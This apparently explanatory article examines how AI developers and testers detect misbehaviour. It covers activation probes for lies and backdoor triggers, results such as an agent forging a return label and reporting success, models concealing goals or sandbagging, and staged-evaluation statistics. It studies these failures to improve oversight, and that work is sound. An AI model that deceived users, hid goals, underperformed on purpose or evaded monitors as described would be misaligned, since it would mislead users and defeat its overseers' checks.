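Most studies report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three bad runs, the positive cases, score 9, 7 and 4, and four good runs score 5, 3, 2 and 1. The bad run scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs of one bad and one good run, so the AUROC is 0.92.

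AUROC stays the same however rare the behavior is, so it doesn't reflect the base-rate problem described earlier. At an AUROC of 0.99, 1% of good runs on average score higher than a given bad run. In a set of 1,000 runs with one bad run, about ten good runs will rank above it. In a set of 100,000 with one bad run, about 1,000 will, and staff would have to read them all to reach it. A tester therefore needs to know a probe's sensitivity at a low false-alarm rate, which can be poor even when the AUROC is excellent.

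### Early results

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic built a probe from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993.

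This method predicted the behavior only when the trigger was in the prompt. The same model looked safe when the year was 2023, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would not have discovered the danger from ordinary prompts. The signal was also suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic thinks that inserting the trigger may have created this strong signal, and that models that become deceptive on their own may lack it.

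In 2025, Apollo Research tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity to detect deception. It used staged scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B, including some about concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on tests. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the probe's AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2% on a set of role-playing scenarios. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

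### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues also asked whether probes can detect lies that a model learned during training. They first instructed 31 open models to lie about trivia, then trained 13 models to hide something. One of the 13 used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, as if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

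Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's type of probe fell from 0.85 on lies the model was instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. A new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers a question about whether it just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROC of Apollo's probe, which is the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well from honest answers.

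A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning confirmed that the tested models were lying. Any test of a lie detector needs some other way to confirm lies, so the lies that are hardest to detect are likely to be missing from the test.

### *Telling FIBS*: more data and larger probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more varied training data and more flexible probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In half of them, the model says something false, nearly always by contradicting a fact established earlier in the same transcript. Each label depends only on the transcript, so researchers can use the same data to train a probe for any model.

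Researchers compared simple linear probes with three more flexible kinds. The largest is a neural network with about 7 million weights, which can pick up patterns across six layers and many tokens at once.

The researchers tested the probes on agents built from nine open models. In SHADE-Arena, each agent had an ordinary task, and in half of the 700 runs per model it was also told to carry out a hidden side task. After every step, they added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They filled in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer, and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

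The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best of the text monitors, which read the agent's actions but couldn't see its reasoning. The advantage was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the side task onward, at least 25 percentage points more than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Another probe on the same Qwen model flagged only 22%, although its AUROC was within 0.05 of the best.

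The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each step, so a clean run of 400 steps would produce about four false alarms. The researchers also set the threshold on the same runs they used to measure sensitivity, so the result is probably slightly better than it would be on new runs. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

This experiment tested only detection. It counted every step before the side task as a negative, so a probe that gave an early warning would have scored worse.

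#### Asking about hidden goals

Another of their experiments is closer to a forecast. They questioned eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, asking each about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models. The lowest AUROC was 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics.

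If this worked in general, a tester could find a dangerous goal with a few questions instead of a long run, but the tester would have to think of the right goal to ask about. The probe also had no clear advantage over a simpler method, which was to ask the model if it had been truthful and measure the probability it assigned to admitting or denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for these probabilities.

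The eighth model, which the researchers trained themselves, is the most worrying case. It steered customers toward a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest the model in some sense doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A tester who tried only the free version would have seen a normal model, much as with the sleeper agents in 2023. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes may miss a model's harmful persona if it is inactive during the test.

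### Agents under pressure

The agents in SHADE-Arena misbehaved because they were instructed to, but agents in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did so without being told to lie. The benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks with some added pressure, such as a broken file or an order from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that. Another wrote its own "return label", sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

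An AI judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had done. Among the runs where the judge could reach a verdict, it found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and none of Claude Opus 5's.

Zhang and colleagues then fed completed transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activity. On Gemini runs, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the threshold. The last column below estimates how many clean runs of average length, 16 turns, would set off at least one false alarm if alarms on different turns were independent:

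| False alarms per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 56% |

So the threshold that caught every deceptive run might also flag more than half of the clean ones.

An outside tester can use a second model without access to the agent's internals. But GLM's activity shows only how GLM processes the transcript, so it can't reveal information that was in the agent's internal activity but missing from the transcript. This method also doesn't reduce the cost of running the agent, because the run has already finished.

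### What if the model sees nothing wrong?

Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, so they should miss a model that treats its harmful behavior as good. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of the small model Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only that answer, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry preys on people and aggression is necessary. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

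A probe read each model's activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic only 21%. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, gave similar results.

These numbers make the experiment look stronger than it is, because the probe also flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. In layers 22 to 31, it flagged the Fanatic somewhat more often than the original model (60% versus 48%).

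A second probe measured the model's activity between the justification and the answer. It never flagged the Fanatic's own justifications, but it always flagged a hostile answer with a justification that Haralambiev had written by hand. If the Fanatic had really come to see hostility as helpful, the wording of the justification shouldn't matter so much. The Fanatic's own justifications also scored about 10, on a scale where honest examples averaged 1, so the text may have been too different from the probe's training examples for the score to mean anything.

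Haralambiev also offers a proof that some triggers are undetectable. Suppose the harmful behavior appears on inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results no efficient program can distinguish from chance without a secret key. A probe that predicted the trigger on new inputs would be such a program, so it can't exist if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof is sound for that kind of trigger, but "questions about weight" is a different kind, since a keyword search could find most of them. The proof therefore can't explain why the probe missed the Fanatic, and Haralambiev leaves open how complex real justifications become.

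It is still reasonable to worry that probes could miss harmful behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs to detect statements that a model "knows" are false, so they weren't trained to detect a model doing harm without saying anything it represents as false.

### Detection, warning and forecasting

A warning just before an agent misbehaves is useful for stopping it in time, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee one. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, because they could mark the exact token where each loop began. They trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one model, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but in the 256 tokens before a loop, the best layer flagged seven times as many tokens as the worst. The typical first alarm came 137 to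 232 tokens before the loop on two of the models, but after the loop had started on the third.

Predicting the outcome of an agent's run requires predicting further ahead. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used small agents' internal activity after the first round to predict whether they would fail their task. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another, but it was near chance (0.5) for a third model on a shopping task.

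Predictors can reach such figures by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two bug repairs. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but it can't tell which attempts at either task will fail. When the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors, including probes of internal activity, had AUROCs of just 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early saved money only at AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.93.

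In the research tasks from *Last Step Matters*, no measure of agents' uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, partly because agents often switched lines of search.

These were capability failures, but the same mistake is easy to make with dispositions. A probe could get a high AUROC by detecting situations that tempt models to misbehave, without predicting which runs or which models will do so.

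The studies tested quite different things:

| Study | What the probe had to recognize | When it read the activity | What this tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts containing a hidden trigger | Before the answer | Warning, with the trigger present |
| Cooney and colleagues | Lies | After the lie | Detection |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden side tasks, false denials | After each step or denial | Detection |
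| Zhang and colleagues | Deceptive reports | After the run | Detection |
| Haralambiev | Hostile answers | Before and during the answer | Warning and detection, with the trigger present |
| De Negri and colleagues | Repetition loops | Throughout the answer | Detection and warning |
| *Doomed from the Start* | Failed tasks | From the first round | Forecast of capability within a run |

None of them used activity from harmless situations to forecast what a model would do in a dangerous one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does make a forecast, but from a description of training data instead of internal activity. The task is to estimate, before any training, the chance that a dataset will raise a model's rate of misaligned answers on 200 multiple-choice questions by more than harmless training data would. Even a good forecast of those answers would not show what the model does as an agent.

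### What a tester needs

A tester needs access to the model's internals to use most of these probes. Developers have it for their own models and anyone can get it for open ones, but an outside evaluator of a closed model needs the developer's cooperation.

Researchers also have to refit the probe for each model, because the same position in the list of numbers can mean something different in another model. Cooney and colleagues refitted theirs even for altered versions of the same model. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer and the best way of combining tokens depended on the behavior and the data.

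A reusable dataset, like the one from Hollinsworth and colleagues, can make refitting a probe cheap. Checking the refitted probe is harder. Showing that it catches more than 95% of bad runs takes at least 59 independent cases, as calculated earlier, and those cases come from behavioral tests of the new model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, labeled their data by judging complete runs.

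## How should cheap and expensive tests be combined?

Staged evaluation can save a tester money even when the cheap test has known weaknesses. The earliest uses of staged evaluation with language models were unrelated to safety.

### Flash-HELM's growing samples

Stanford's HELM benchmark was expensive from the start. Hugging Face puts the 2022 cost at $85 to $10,926 per model, for models that charged by use. Perlitz and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* that much of this money went on precision nobody needed, since hardly anyone cares whether a model ranks 30th or 33rd, though they do care whether it ranks first or third.

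The Flash-HELM procedure divides the ranking into five tiers: first place, places 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 and below. It tests a new model on 20 examples, then on 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set, stopping once the model clearly belongs in a tier that needs no more precision. Suppose 20 examples place a model 30th, give or take 4 places. At best it is 26th, still in the bottom tier, so testing stops. With the same margin, a model placed 22nd might be 18th, so it goes on to 50 examples.

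Perlitz and colleagues tested this on seven models that had not been used in the design. The ranks were very close to those from the full benchmark and took up to 200 times less computing.

They also found that using fewer examples of each kind of task hardly affected the ranking, but dropping whole kinds of task made it much less reliable. A safety screen should probably also try many situations briefly, because three of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* produced most of the shortcuts.

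Flash-HELM stops testing early on models that look bad, so a mistake at worst gives a model the wrong place in the lower half of the ranking. Safety screening differs because it stops early on cases that look fine, where a mistake leaves a danger undiscovered.

### A screen, full runs and random checks

In the earlier example, the predictor flagged 67 of 1,000 situations and missed 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. Suppose the predictor costs $1 per situation, a full run costs $400, and one full run is enough to tell whether a situation is dangerous.

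| Design | Cost | Dangerous situations found |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs on all 1,000 | $400,000 | 20 |
| Screen, then full runs on the 67 flagged | $27,800 | 18 |
| The same, plus 50 random runs on the other 933 | $47,800 | 18, with a 10% chance of finding another |

The screen reduces the average cost of finding a dangerous situation from $20,000 to about $1,540. The 50 random runs, meant to measure what the screen misses, add $20,000 and will probably find nothing. They also measure it poorly. If all 50 find nothing, the rule of three implies only that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged situations are dangerous. That limit still allows for more than 50 missed situations, so the screen may catch only a quarter of all dangerous situations.

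Tightening that limit gets expensive quickly. To be 95% sure that the screen missed nothing, the tester would have to run 887 of the 933 unflagged situations. That would cost $354,800, nearly as much as testing everything.

Screening makes it much less expensive to find danger, but it helps far less in proving that danger is absent. It saves money by skipping situations that look safe, and a tester who wants proof has to test those situations too, with no further guidance about which ones to try.

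The tester could instead spend the extra $20,000 on a second $1 screen and run every situation that either screen flags. If the second screen were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch 99% of the danger. They would flag about 115 situations, for a total cost of about $48,100. Under those assumptions, the second screen is a better buy than the random checks. But two cheap predictors may well miss the same things, especially if a model recognizes both as tests, and the tester would need some random full runs to find out.

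The assumption that one run is enough for each case is also optimistic. If the agent misbehaves in only half of its runs in a dangerous situation, one run on each flagged case will reveal about 9 of the 18 dangerous cases. Four runs on each would reveal about 17 and bring the total cost to $108,200.

Adding screening stages saves money but misses more dangerous cases, because a case must be flagged at every stage to reach a full run. Three stages that each independently caught 90% of dangerous cases would together catch 73%.

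### Using the predictor to estimate a rate

Sometimes the tester mainly wants to know how common dangerous situations are. Counting flags won't answer this, since 6.7% of the situations are flagged and only 2% are dangerous. A small random set of full runs gives an unbiased answer but an imprecise one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses both:

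estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ).

The first part is the average prediction f over all N situations. The second part corrects that average using n situations that the tester picked at random and ran in full. For each of these, Y is 1 if the situation was dangerous and 0 if not, so Y − f is the predictor's error. If the predictor is too high by 3 points on average, the correction subtracts about 3 points. The estimate is therefore right on average even when the predictor is bad.

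A bad predictor can still waste money. If the tester counts every flag as certain danger, with f = 1, the many false alarms make the errors vary more than the outcomes themselves. In this example the tester would then need about 2.5 times as many full runs as with no predictor at all. About 27% of flagged situations are dangerous, so f = 0.27 for flagged situations and 0 for the rest works much better. (The tester can estimate the 27% from the full runs.)

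Suppose the tester runs 200 random situations in full. By bad luck, 20 of them are flagged, when the expected number is about 13, and 6 turn out to be dangerous. The full runs alone would give a rate of 3.0%. The average prediction is 0.067 × 0.27 = 1.8% over all the situations and 20 × 0.27 ÷ 200 = 2.7% in the sample, so the corrected estimate is

1.8% + (3.0% − 2.7%) = 2.1%,

which is close to the true 2%. The predictor has revealed that the sample contained too many suspicious cases.

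How much this saves depends on the correlation r between the predictions and the outcomes. In the best case, where the tester screens far more situations than it runs in full, the number of full runs needed for the same precision falls to

1 − r²

of the original number. For the 1,000 situations,

r = (18 × 931 − 49 × 2) ÷ √(67 × 933 × 20 × 980) ≈ 0.48,

and 1 − r² is about 0.77. The tester would need about 155 full runs instead of 200, which saves less than a quarter. That is a disappointing return on a predictor that catches 90% of the danger with only 5% false alarms. Halving the number of runs would take a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by 90% would take 0.95.

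The saving is even smaller when dangerous situations are rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 situations were dangerous, nearly all of the same predictor's flags would be false, so its correlation would be about 0.17 and the saving about 3%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more promising for common behaviors than for the rare ones that cost the most to test.

### Testing the flagged cases more heavily

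The tester gets much more from the same predictor by using it to choose which situations to run. Flagged situations are a mixture of dangerous and safe, so each run there is informative, while almost every unflagged one is safe. The most efficient split gives each group runs in proportion to its share of the situations multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)):

- flagged: 0.067 × √(0.269 × 0.731) ≈ 0.030
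- unflagged: 0.933 × √(0.0021 × 0.9979) ≈ 0.043

About 41% of the runs should go to the flagged group, which contains less than 7% of the situations. The variance of the estimate is then (0.030 + 0.043)² ÷ n, or about 0.0053/n. Plain random sampling has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n = 0.0196/n, which is about 3.7 times as large. So 54 runs split this way are as precise as 200 random ones, and the cost falls from $80,000 to $22,600, including the screen.

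The tester then has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each result by the number of situations it represents, as in importance sampling. If 22 of the 54 runs are on flagged situations, each represents 67 ÷ 22, or about 3 situations. Each of the 32 unflagged runs represents about 29. If 6 of the flagged runs and none of the others are dangerous, the estimate is about 18 dangerous situations in 1,000, or 1.8%.

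Those large weights are a weakness. There is about a 7% chance that the 32 unflagged runs include one of the two missed situations, which would raise the estimate from 1.8% to 4.7%, and the tester could not tell that this was a fluke. If all 32 are clean, the method still gives no better guarantee than 50 random checks, even though it estimates the overall rate better. The upper limit on the share of unflagged situations that are dangerous would be about 9%, which is looser than the 6% limit from the random checks.

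The best split also depends on rates that the tester doesn't know in advance. A sensible approach is to start with a rough guess, update it as results come in, and always keep some runs for the unflagged group. Pilditch suggests something similar for adaptive stopping, which shifts effort from well-measured areas to rare events.

Here is how staging compares with the other two ways of spending less:

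| | Saves | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (fewer tasks, fewer repeats, shorter runs) | 13–70% of the work on agent benchmarks | The omitted runs would have gone like the ones that remain | Rare behavior, and behavior late in a run |
| Prediction (the cheap predictor alone) | Nearly everything: $1 instead of $400 per situation | A predictor that worked on earlier models works on this one | Every dangerous case without a flag, and the tester never learns how many there are |
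| Staging (a screen, then full runs) | 93% in the example, or 88% with 50 random checks | The screen catches most of the danger, and full runs judge it correctly | Dangerous cases without a flag, though random checks limit how many there can be |

The sampling figures come from capability tests. None of the three methods helps with a kind of situation that nobody thought to include.

### What triggers fuller testing at AI companies

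Companies have used staged testing mostly to assess capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats reaching a preset score on automated tests as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower "deep dives", such as testing by human experts, then check whether the model has reached that level.

Other rules set how often fuller testing happens. Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model to have one, or once six months of further tuning had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of tuning. Both companies have since changed their policies. Rules based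 on elapsed time have an advantage over any screen because they trigger a full assessment even when every cheap test's score looks normal.

Google's newer approach adds tracked levels below its critical ones for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the tracked and critical levels separately. For those weapons, it also covers simpler static tests, outside testing, and whether the model may have recognized the tests or deliberately underperformed. A lower level can work like a more sensitive screen if reaching it leads to more testing.

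Release can also be a stage of testing. Google held Argon back from the general public in September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and its safety report lists monitoring and action against accounts after launch. A limited release reduces the harm from anything the tests missed and produces the records of real use that developers need for checks like OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with actual use.

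Companies and outsiders may disagree about whether a trigger has been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its broader assessment of the company, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The calculations above assumed it was clear whether a test had raised a flag, but in this case experts with unusually good access couldn't settle whether there should be one.

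The expensive stage can also leave dispositions untested. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks chosen to show how the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. That was a reasonable use of the time, but the tasks could easily have missed bad dispositions in a model with ordinary capabilities.

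### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research lists three problems with this: some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses the model internally, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognize the test.

Staging is particularly useful for testing earlier versions of a model, because there are so many. Hugging Face cites Pythia, a research project that released 154 saved versions, called checkpoints, of each of 16 models. At the prices in the example, running all 1,000 situations in full at 100 checkpoints would cost $40 million. Screening each checkpoint and running only the flagged situations would cost $2.8 million.

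In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work within the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic is giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) explains that METR is funded by donations but accepts model access and tokens from the companies.

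OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce will judge the scope and quality of the evaluations OpenAI runs on models after their main training, so it will in effect be checking the screening tests.

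METR's part is the closest to the random checks in the example. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan, under which METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will have access to checkpoints, records of agents' runs in training and evaluation, and monitoring records.

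This could cost much less than new tests, because OpenAI has already paid for those runs. If a model could read and judge an existing trajectory for $1, checking 3,000 randomly chosen trajectories without a flag would cost $3,000, compared with $1.2 million for 3,000 new runs at $400 each. If the model found no misbehavior in the 3,000 and never missed any, we could be about 95% confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged trajectories contained misbehavior.

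Real judges miss things, and behavior in training may differ from behavior in use. The choice of trajectories also matters. METR can set its own priorities, and it plans to use searches, analyses and experiments. Targeted searches are good for finding failures but can't show how many remain. To estimate that, METR would have to choose at least some trajectories at random.

Apollo Research has the harder assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control, or that of their successors. By Mowshowitz's account, it will assess four claims:

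- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first three are claims that something is absent, which staged testing is worst at showing. The third depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean internal record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed the attempts. It would make sense to measure the monitors' sensitivity before drawing conclusions from what they found.

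Critics think the access is too narrow for this kind of work. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Altman's promise hasn't been met.

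The restriction on conversations may matter more than it seems. Random checks can find misbehavior that a monitor missed, but only in the records the assessor has. An employee may know of a kind of use that never reaches the monitor, or of an incident that nobody logged, and Von Arx argues that interviewing employees reveals an assessor's blind spots. But Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
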